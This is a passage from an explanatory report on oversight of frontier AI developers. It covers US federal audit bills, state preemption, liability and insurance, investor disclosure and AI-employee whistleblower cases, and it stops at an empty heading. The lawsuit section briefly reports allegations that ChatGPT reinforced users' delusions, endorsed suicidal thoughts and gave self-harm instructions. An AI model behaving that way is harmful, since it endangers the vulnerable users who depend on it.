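Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that audits would happen every six months and that the centre could order extra ones, for example after an incident. Developers would have to give auditors unredacted records, subject to reasonable security precautions.

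These auditors would have a much bigger job than those in Illinois. They would check both whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

The sponsors revised the frontier provisions and introduced them in July as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the bill, a large developer would need a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, from a firm that would not need a licence. A very large developer would also need a licensed IVO to continuously assess whether its precautions are adequate, including for models it uses only internally, and to report at least every six months.

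The bill defines size partly by spending. A large developer is one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years and taken in more than $50 million. A very large developer has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion. A laboratory with rich investors and few customers could fall outside the state laws, which define size only by revenue, and still be covered by the federal bill.

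The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the government's copy. The bill is less clear about the yearly audits. One clause gives officials the redacted report, while another requires a developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

The federal bill's daily penalties could make a large difference. If a court treated the missing weapons test as a violation that lasted until someone ran the test, a 200-day delay could cost $200 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The gap may be smaller, though, because the state laws don't clearly cap a continuing violation at one penalty a day, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

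The June draft was weak on what happens after a bad audit. Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that a developer could hire an auditor, open its files and then ignore the recommendations. The FRONTIER Act partly fixes this. It requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional suspension would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with the option of renewal, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

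Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only after persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act without going to court first, and the developer would have to challenge the order. Safety advocates called Anthropic's version weaker than the bill already before Congress.

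### What would happen to the state laws?

All these federal proposals would preempt, or override, some state law. The June draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. This ban was narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it still angered many Democrats and safety groups, while some Republicans disliked the regulation that came with it.

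Bullock thinks courts would read the phrase broadly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because in practice it regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which was a federal matter. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law about selling chatbots if companies could comply only by training their models differently. Some child safety laws could be at risk, and the draft contained no child safety provisions in exchange.

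The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause more closely matches what the bill provides. States couldn't impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting obligations for catastrophic risk from frontier models, but they could keep their laws protecting minors and regulating how people use AI. The sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as the clause's targets. The clause in Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, but the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

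Replacing three state laws with one stronger federal law seems a reasonable trade, and Bullock would accept one of that kind. Illinois has no agency with much experience of supervising technical audits, while the Commerce Department has decades of it. The Illinois act also gives officials no explicit power to write detailed rules. But if preemption took effect at once, the Illinois audits might end before any federal ones began. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the department licensed one with room for a client, and the yearly audits would start a year after the bill passed.

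For now, the states are ahead of Congress. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse.

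### Is there anything to audit against?

The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but there is no accepted equivalent for the risk that an AI model will help kill thousands of people. Bullock considers the phrase too vague to guarantee a working system.

In the yearly compliance audit, an accountant who has never trained a model could do much of the work of checking whether a company ran the tests it promised.

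Judging whether the tests were good enough is far harder. The FRONTIER Act leaves the methods to the IVOs. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own measurements and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Commerce Department, advised by expert panels, would have to find every element of the plan adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this approach because a law with detailed technical standards would soon be obsolete. That is a good reason to keep the details out of the statute, but the department would still need a way to tell whether a plausible plan is actually good.

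The bill does set a goal for precautions, which are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model promises benefits worth $20 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent would expect a loss of $10 billion and pass the model, while one that puts it at 3 percent would expect a loss of $30 billion and fail it. Nobody can yet measure that probability well enough to say which IVO is right.

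Another problem with the formula is that most of the benefits might go to the developer and its customers, while the people who would die in an attack may never have used the model. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a political decision, and the bill would leave much of it to a private firm. Congress could narrow the question, for instance by asking only whether a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. That would still be hard to answer, but two competent firms would at least be estimating the same thing.

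### Finding auditors who are good enough

The FRONTIER Act seems designed to handle a shortage of auditors. The duty to hire an IVO would begin only after an IVO with spare capacity is licensed, IVOs could subcontract specialist work, and a congressional watchdog would report on the audit market every year.

They were probably right to worry. METR's recent eleven-week study at Anthropic dealt mainly with one question, how fast AI was speeding up research. An IVO would have to assess a company's whole framework, its governance, its monitoring and its response to every risk it detected, and repeat that assessment over time. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, where many of the people who know enough to do the job have worked.

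The country doesn't need hundreds of audit firms, because there are only a handful of very large developers. A legal requirement would also give accounting firms and evaluators a reason to hire and train people, since they could count on having clients. Enough auditors could probably be ready for compliance audits by 2028. Adequacy assessments will be harder to staff, because the science behind them hardly exists and more funding can't quickly produce experts in it.

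A shortage also affects how strict auditors can be. Bullock expects auditors chosen and paid by developers to compete over who causes the least trouble. Illinois law requires an auditor to be independent and competent, but a firm can meet both conditions and still be known for asking few questions.

Licensing sets a minimum standard for audit firms. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for IVOs, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting licensed firms compete and for letting the government revoke a firm's licence if its work is inadequate. A developer could still look for the most lenient licensed firm, but that firm would risk losing its licence.

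How much it would lose depends on whether the threat to revoke its licence is believable. If there are only two or three IVOs, revoking one licence could leave a developer with no legal way to comply, so officials might put up with mediocre work instead. Expensive licences would make this worse. The firms that won the first licences would already have approved plans, trained staff and clients, and a newcomer would have to pay for all of these before earning anything.

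The grounds for revocation could also distort the reports. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO could therefore protect itself by listing every weakness it could think of, and officials would have no easy way to tell which one mattered.

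A simpler way to stop developers from shopping around for evaluators is to have someone else choose. Under California's ASSURE Act, the state would assign evaluators, much as the regulator did in the Gujarat experiment. Unlike competition, assignment can work even with very few qualified firms. The state would need to assign them well, and a firm that wanted more work might try to please officials instead of developers. That still seems the smaller danger, since officials don't profit from an early release.

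### Should a clean audit protect a company in court?

Some lawmakers have wanted to reward companies for passing audits. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in a lawsuit over the injury.

The argument for protecting audited developers from lawsuits is strongest where audits are voluntary. A developer has little reason to pay for a thorough audit that might embarrass it, and legal protection would give it a good one. A jury may also be poorly equipped to decide, years later, whether a company's safety tests were reasonable by the standards of the time. Where the law requires an audit, the first argument no longer applies, because the company has to have one anyway.

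A liability shield also makes a lenient auditor more valuable. In Illinois, a clean report spares a company embarrassment and perhaps a fine of $1 million. If the same report could defeat a claim for billions of dollars, the company would have far more reason to find an auditor willing to sign it. The victims would bear the losses from the auditor's mistake, although they did not choose the auditor. There is also no accepted standard for adequacy, so a court would be treating one firm's opinion as the answer to a question that experts dispute.

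The skipped weapons test shows how badly a complete shield from liability could work. An auditor who trusted the checklist might certify the company in good faith, and the false entry would then protect the people responsible for it. A fairer rule would let the company show the jury its clean audit report as evidence of care, unless it had misled the auditor or withheld records.

The Great American AI Act draft would instead make IVOs immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The draft would not change ordinary injury claims against developers. Immunity makes it easier to recruit auditors, since a small nonprofit could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe and might refuse the work if it were liable. But Bullock thinks the distant prospect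 of a lawsuit is the main thing that would discourage companies from hiring rubber-stamp auditors in an unlicensed system like Illinois's. With immunity, a careless IVO would mainly have to fear losing its licence, so deterrence would depend mostly on whether officials would dare to revoke it. Congress could keep the protection for honest mistakes and withdraw it from an auditor who signed off on tests without asking to see the results.

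## Can customers, insurers, investors and lawsuits discipline a developer?

Most audit proposals are still bills, and the Illinois audits don't start until 2028. Customers, insurers, investors and injured people can act now, because contract law, securities law and the law of negligence already apply to AI companies. Each of these groups can cost a developer money, but only if it finds out that something is wrong.

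### Customers and suppliers

A large customer can write a developer's safety promises into the contract. A hospital group might require the developer to follow its published framework, report serious incidents within days and let an auditor inspect its test records. If the developer broke these terms, the hospital group could suspend payment, end the contract or claim damages. Similarly, many businesses already refuse to buy software until the seller provides a SOC 2 report, which is an auditor's report on its data security controls.

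A customer such as a hospital group has less reason to pay for a check on weapons tests than for one on data security, because a biological attack would mostly hurt strangers, while a data breach hurts the customer. It may also have little bargaining power. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers.

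Governments are better placed to discipline developers, since they buy a lot and are supposed to care about the public. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments should recognise effective private safety standards in their procurement rules. A developer might then have to pass an audit before it could bid for a contract.

Customers have sued over a promise they could check for themselves. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a suit over Anthropic's offer of "5x or 20x more usage" to subscribers on its top plans. A judge let key claims proceed and dismissed others. Subscribers notice when they hit a usage limit, but they can't tell if a developer never tested its model for weapons risks.

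Customers' interests can also conflict with caution. Users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow their AI development together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

Cloud companies have more leverage, because a developer can't train or run a model without computing power. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler over violent posts, and Parler went offline for about a month. A frontier developer would probably find it harder than Parler did to switch hosts, since few suppliers have enough chips. ChatGPT users have sued Microsoft, alleging that it forced OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send their other claims to arbitration (Law360,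 *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

That dispute is about commercial power, and no cloud company is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer over safety. Amazon could read Parler's posts, but a company that rents out chips doesn't normally see its customer's test results. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so they would damage their own investments by cutting those developers off.

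### Lawsuits by injured people

To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. A product-liability claim instead focuses on a defective design or an inadequate warning. Courts developed that law for physical goods, so lawyers dispute whether a chatbot counts as a product.

Most of the suits in 2025 and 2026 concern chatbots and vulnerable users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that in May 2025 a judge let her claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed, but left open whether the chatbot was a product. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

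In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In one of the cases, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation, according to Mondaq. Courts had not adopted a general theory of what AI developers owe their users.

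Lawsuits have probably led developers to change their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. That November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and reporters were also pressing both companies, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting are closer to the problem of catastrophic risk, because the victims were not the ones using the product. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the small British Columbia town. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Sam Altman later apologised for not alerting the police to the banned account. Survivors,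 witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. The province's premier blamed 30 of the suits on OpenAI leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

These plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to people it had never dealt with. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. That defence looks weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where OpenAI had already banned the shooter once.

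### What lawsuits bring to light

A lawsuit can uncover documents through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI fought to keep the shooter's chat logs secret. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. In a stalking case, a judge gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand a man's chat logs to his ex-girlfriend's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

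Discovery can reach a company's internal records as well as its chat logs. Chat logs show what a model told a user, but a skipped safety test would show up only in the internal records. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 about a 52-page memo he had sent to board members two years earlier, in which he accused chief executive Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said publicly only that he was "not consistently candid" with it.

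Lawyers still need to know what to ask for. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI over copyright accuse it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they asked the judge to penalise the company. If they are right, even rich and experienced plaintiffs can spend years without learning what a developer has. A settlement can also end a case before the most revealing documents become public.

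### Why attorneys general enforce the frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois leave the enforcement of their frontier AI laws to their attorneys general, so a private person cannot sue merely because a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. Someone who is injured can still bring an ordinary negligence suit, and a breach of the developer's own framework might be useful evidence.

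One reason is that a skipped test often harms no one. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people can't sue for damages in federal court over a legal violation that did them no concrete harm. State courts can allow such suits, but legislators worry about the size of the damages. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints without proper consent, for at least $1,000 per violation. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan was a separate violation, and the burger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion. The legislature limited the damages the next year.

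A public enforcer can also ignore trivial breaches, and having only one makes conflicting readings of a vague new law less likely. But enforcement then depends on one office, which may lack technical staff or have other priorities.

State attorneys general can be aggressive without a frontier AI law. Eight attorneys general, none from the three states with such laws, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety. They cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The attorneys general rely partly on whistleblowers' accounts to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers.

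### Liability or regulation?

The case for relying on liability is that developers know more than officials about how to make their models safe. A regulator has to work out which tests to require, and its rules may be obsolete within a year. Courts instead make developers pay for the harm they cause, so developers look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Careful companies also avoid the cost of complying with rules they don't need.

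In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell set out when liability works better than regulation. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. Regulation has the advantage when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit. All three conditions apply to frontier AI, so liability alone is a poor fit for its largest risks.

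A developer might escape a suit because causation is hard to prove. The attacker made their own choices and may have used textbooks, other models or skilled accomplices. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the developer would expect to pay only half the damages. Lawsuits are also so slow that the developer may have replaced the model several times before a court rules, and no award can undo mass deaths. Victims who are strangers to the developer may also struggle to show that it owed them a duty, a problem the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs face.

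Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that the company pays for the risk it took while it still has money. This is only a partial answer, because a smaller accident has to happen first and the court would need internal records to judge how close the company came to something worse.

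### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Suppose a developer has assets of $40 billion, and an attack using its model would cause $200 billion of damage. Delaying the release to run more tests would cost the company $500 million and reduce the chance of an attack by one percentage point. For society, the delay is worth 1 percent of $200 billion, or $2 billion, so the company ought to wait. But the company can't lose more than it has, so the delay saves it only 1 percent of $40 billion, or $400 million, which is less than the $500 million the delay would cost.

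Insurance could change that decision. Suppose an insurer would pay $20 billion on top of the developer's own $40 billion. The delay would reduce the insurer's expected loss by $200 million. If the insurer knew about the tests, it could pass on that saving as a lower premium.

| Situation | What the delay saves the developer | Does a $500 million delay pay? |
|---|---|---|
| It could pay all the damage | $2 billion | Yes |
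| It has $40 billion and no insurance | $400 million | No |
| It also has $20 billion of insurance, and the insurer can verify the tests | $600 million | Yes |
| It has the same insurance, but the insurer can't verify the tests | $400 million | No |

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many start-ups plausibly couldn't. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, was a borderline case. After its first day of public trading, it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026). But market value isn't cash, and Anthropic's would probably collapse after a catastrophe, just when victims needed the money.

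Trout was surprised to conclude that limited assets are not the main problem. He doubts that Altman or Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share matters at least as much, because a start-up that falls behind could fail long before any catastrophe. If he is right, a developer might skip the delay even when the figures show it to be worthwhile.

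### What insurers have done so far

An insurer can charge careless companies more, require safety measures or refuse cover. Trout and colleagues point to a good precedent, Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Another is a later project that pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop best practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply.

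Insurers have mostly been backing away from AI risks. Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers may be covering risks they never priced. In late 2025 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. By November 2026 exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). But the market remains split. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still neither mentioned nor excluded AI in September.

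Exclusions could encourage safety if a company could regain its cover by passing an audit. A blanket exclusion provides no such incentive, because careful and careless companies lose the same cover. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

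Insurers have good reason to be nervous about covering AI catastrophes, because they normally set prices from past claims and nobody has a record of such catastrophes. Trout and colleagues also argue that models change too fast for old claims to be a good guide.

Many customers may also suffer losses at once. An insurer might have 10,000 business customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If every customer uses the same model and the danger is a single flaw that would affect them all, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. The average cost is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

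Ordinary policies do not cover the largest losses. Trout notes that existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. He proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want the other developers inspected. He would bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, but he argues for a mandate partly because the market does not provide this cover by itself.

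Even a mutual insurer would need developers to answer its questions honestly. Critics of insurance as a form of regulation cite insurers that encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. If a developer wrongly told its insurer that it had run every promised test, the insurer might later cancel the policy. That would punish the developer, but it could also leave victims with less compensation.

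### Investors and Anthropic's listing

Investors can punish a developer for misleading them, though not simply for being dangerous. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. A false claim about safety testing could lead to a similar case if the truth would have mattered to investors.

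Anthropic took on broader duties when it went public in November 2026. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a seriously misleading registration statement, the document that describes the company to investors, without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. The company must also publish regular financial reports and disclose serious cyberattacks, and its staff now have the whistleblower protections that apply at listed companies.

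The registration statement contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Such warnings inform investors, but they also protect the company, because shareholders who were warned of a risk will struggle to claim later that it was hidden from them. But in 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for describing a security problem as a future possibility when it had already found one. A developer could face the same argument if it warned that it "may" fail to follow its safety policy when it knew it had already skipped a test.

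Anthropic's filings have already included a useful disclosure about safety. On 10 November, the company told investors in an amended registration statement that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a conclusion it based on what it expected from future models. METR had published its assessment five days earlier, so securities law may not have been the only reason for the disclosure.

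Anthropic warns that its governance structure may make it difficult for shareholders to replace directors and managers. This could protect a board that delays a profitable model for safety reasons, but also one that ignores a missing test.

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee a vital risk. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, everyone knew what to investigate, and shareholders used internal documents to argue that the board had no proper system for monitoring safety. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

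In the US, investors who sue a company for fraud generally can't demand its documents until they have given specific facts suggesting that it knew the truth. Their lawyers therefore often look for former employees who will describe what managers knew, and cite them as confidential witnesses. An engineer who found that a safety test was missing and later left the company would be a very valuable witness, but her nondisclosure agreement might make her afraid to talk to the lawyers.

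## What has happened when AI employees raised concerns?

Several AI employees have faced a choice like that engineer's, and a few of their stories have become public. These public cases are a biased sample, because newspapers don't cover an employee who reports a missing test that her manager then runs, or one who notices the gap and keeps quiet.

Publicised cases can prove that a particular thing happened, but they can't show how often speaking up works or how often employees lose their jobs for it. If twenty employees at one company reported safety problems and their managers fixed every one, while twenty at a second company noticed similar problems and said nothing, the two companies would look the same from outside. A third company that dismissed one employee, who then went to the press, would look worse than both, although the second might well be the most dangerous.

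### Evidence that outsiders could check

Before leaving Facebook in 2021, product manager Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In one internal study, about a third of the teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they were already unhappy with their bodies. Facebook replied that the press had misrepresented its research, and Mark Zuckerberg denied that the company put profit before safety. A Facebook executive promised senators that the company wouldn't retaliate against Haugen for talking to them.

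Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram that September. Two years later, more than 40 states sued its parent company, Meta, over harm to young users, though the states had gathered other evidence by then. The documents made Haugen hard to dismiss because Facebook couldn't deny that the research existed, even if it disputed what the research meant.

In late 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, was testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. He found that it would produce sexualised and violent images, including pictures of teenagers with assault rifles. He told Microsoft, which sent him to OpenAI because OpenAI had built the underlying model. By his account, OpenAI never answered. He then published an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, but took it down when Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In early 2024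 he wrote to US senators, the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board.

Jones was still working at Microsoft when he went public. Microsoft said it had good internal channels for concerns like his, and OpenAI said the technique he had reported did not bypass its safety systems. After CNBC covered his complaint in March 2024, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had used.

Anyone with the product could try the prompts, so a reporter could confirm the problem in an afternoon. This is probably why publicity worked so quickly after months of internal reports had achieved little. An engineer who knows about a skipped weapons test can't give a reporter anything so easy to check.

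### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much more capable than people. He was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman a few months earlier, so internal politics may have been a factor.

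Aschenbrenner gave his own account on a podcast that June. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and he shared it with board members after a serious security incident. He said OpenAI gave him a warning for sharing it. The alleged leak was a separate document about preparing for more powerful AI. He had removed what he considered sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he said was normal at OpenAI at the time. He also said the company told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him another warning.

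OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure. The public learned in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages the year before, which made his worry about security look reasonable. The breach isn't evidence of why OpenAI dismissed him, since he could have been right about the danger and still have broken a rule about documents.

### What it cost to leave OpenAI

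Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years and resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He had no single hidden incident to report. OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, and he refused.

According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, by refusing, Kokotajlo risked losing shares he had already earned, worth an estimated $1.7 million to $2 million and about 85 percent of his family's wealth. If those figures are right, the family would have been left with about $300,000 to $350,000.

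The agreement also forbade people who signed it from mentioning that it existed. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017, and over 500 people may have signed. Outsiders heard nothing about the terms until Kokotajlo described his refusal to sign in an online comment on 11 May 2024. Six days later the news site Vox published an investigation, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours.

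Altman apologised and said he hadn't known that the agreements let OpenAI take back shares. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about and approved these terms. OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and never would. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and promised to release most former employees from it, though AIWI counts only five who have said publicly that they were released. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements that summer.

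OpenAI changed course within days of the story, before any court had considered whether the agreements were enforceable. Some OpenAI employees complained to the SEC in July that the company's agreements illegally discouraged people from talking to regulators, but AIWI found no public record of the SEC's response. The press was much faster than the official channel here, though it also had an unusually simple story, in which a rich company was threatening to take a man's savings if he didn't promise to keep quiet.

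OpenAI never took Kokotajlo's shares, and it says it never took anyone's. The threat could still have been very effective, since someone who signed in 2020 and kept quiet for four years would have lost nothing and would not appear in any list of cases. Kokotajlo remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo then helped organise a public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which came out on 4 June 2024. Of its thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six of them withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. They wrote that AI carried serious risks, up to human extinction, and that confidentiality agreements kept them from telling the public what they knew. They asked AI companies to do four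 things:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- give staff an anonymous way to report to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- refrain from retaliating against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last demand goes furthest, because it would let employees judge for themselves when a channel has failed and then publish the company's information.

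OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was important. It pointed to its anonymous hotline and to the board's new safety committee. Google didn't respond to reporters.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. The complaint is fair, but their point was that their contracts forbade them to give details. Readers couldn't tell whether the signatories were holding back alarming facts or only had a general sense that the company was moving too fast. A regulator could have asked them in private, but nobody had a clear duty to ask.

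OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October, and AIWI credits the episode with influencing several later laws and bills. Most of the signatories who gave their names seem to have done well since. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. But these are accomplished researchers in a field short of them, and a junior engineer whose visa depends on her job couldn't safely expect the same.

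### Objecting to a product, and quitting in public

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. Her job included judging such products, and according to the Wall Street Journal, she had told colleagues that she worried about harm to users and doubted that OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination accusation "absolutely false", KFGO reported in February.

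To decide who is right, an outsider would have to see the colleague's complaint and OpenAI's investigation of it, and know how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of the same thing. A company has good reasons to keep this information private, including protecting the person who complained. So even if the dismissal was proper, OpenAI would find it hard to prove that in public.

Other employees resigned and explained why. A researcher left OpenAI because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT could lead to manipulation of users. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, published a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four such departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week.

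Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew much more attention. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. His warnings that people might lose control of AI reached 100 million people on social media, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes him as writing that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Within days, three senators who usually disagree about AI were backing the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The speaker of New York's city council then asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on AI and urged other insiders to come forward (The Straits Times,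 *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

This was a remarkable political success. But Coxon's warning was about the whole race to build more powerful AI, and lawmakers can respond to that only with general rules. It couldn't have helped anyone find out whether a particular company had skipped a particular test. An employee who resigns also can no longer see what the company does next, which is a loss for everyone else.

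### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

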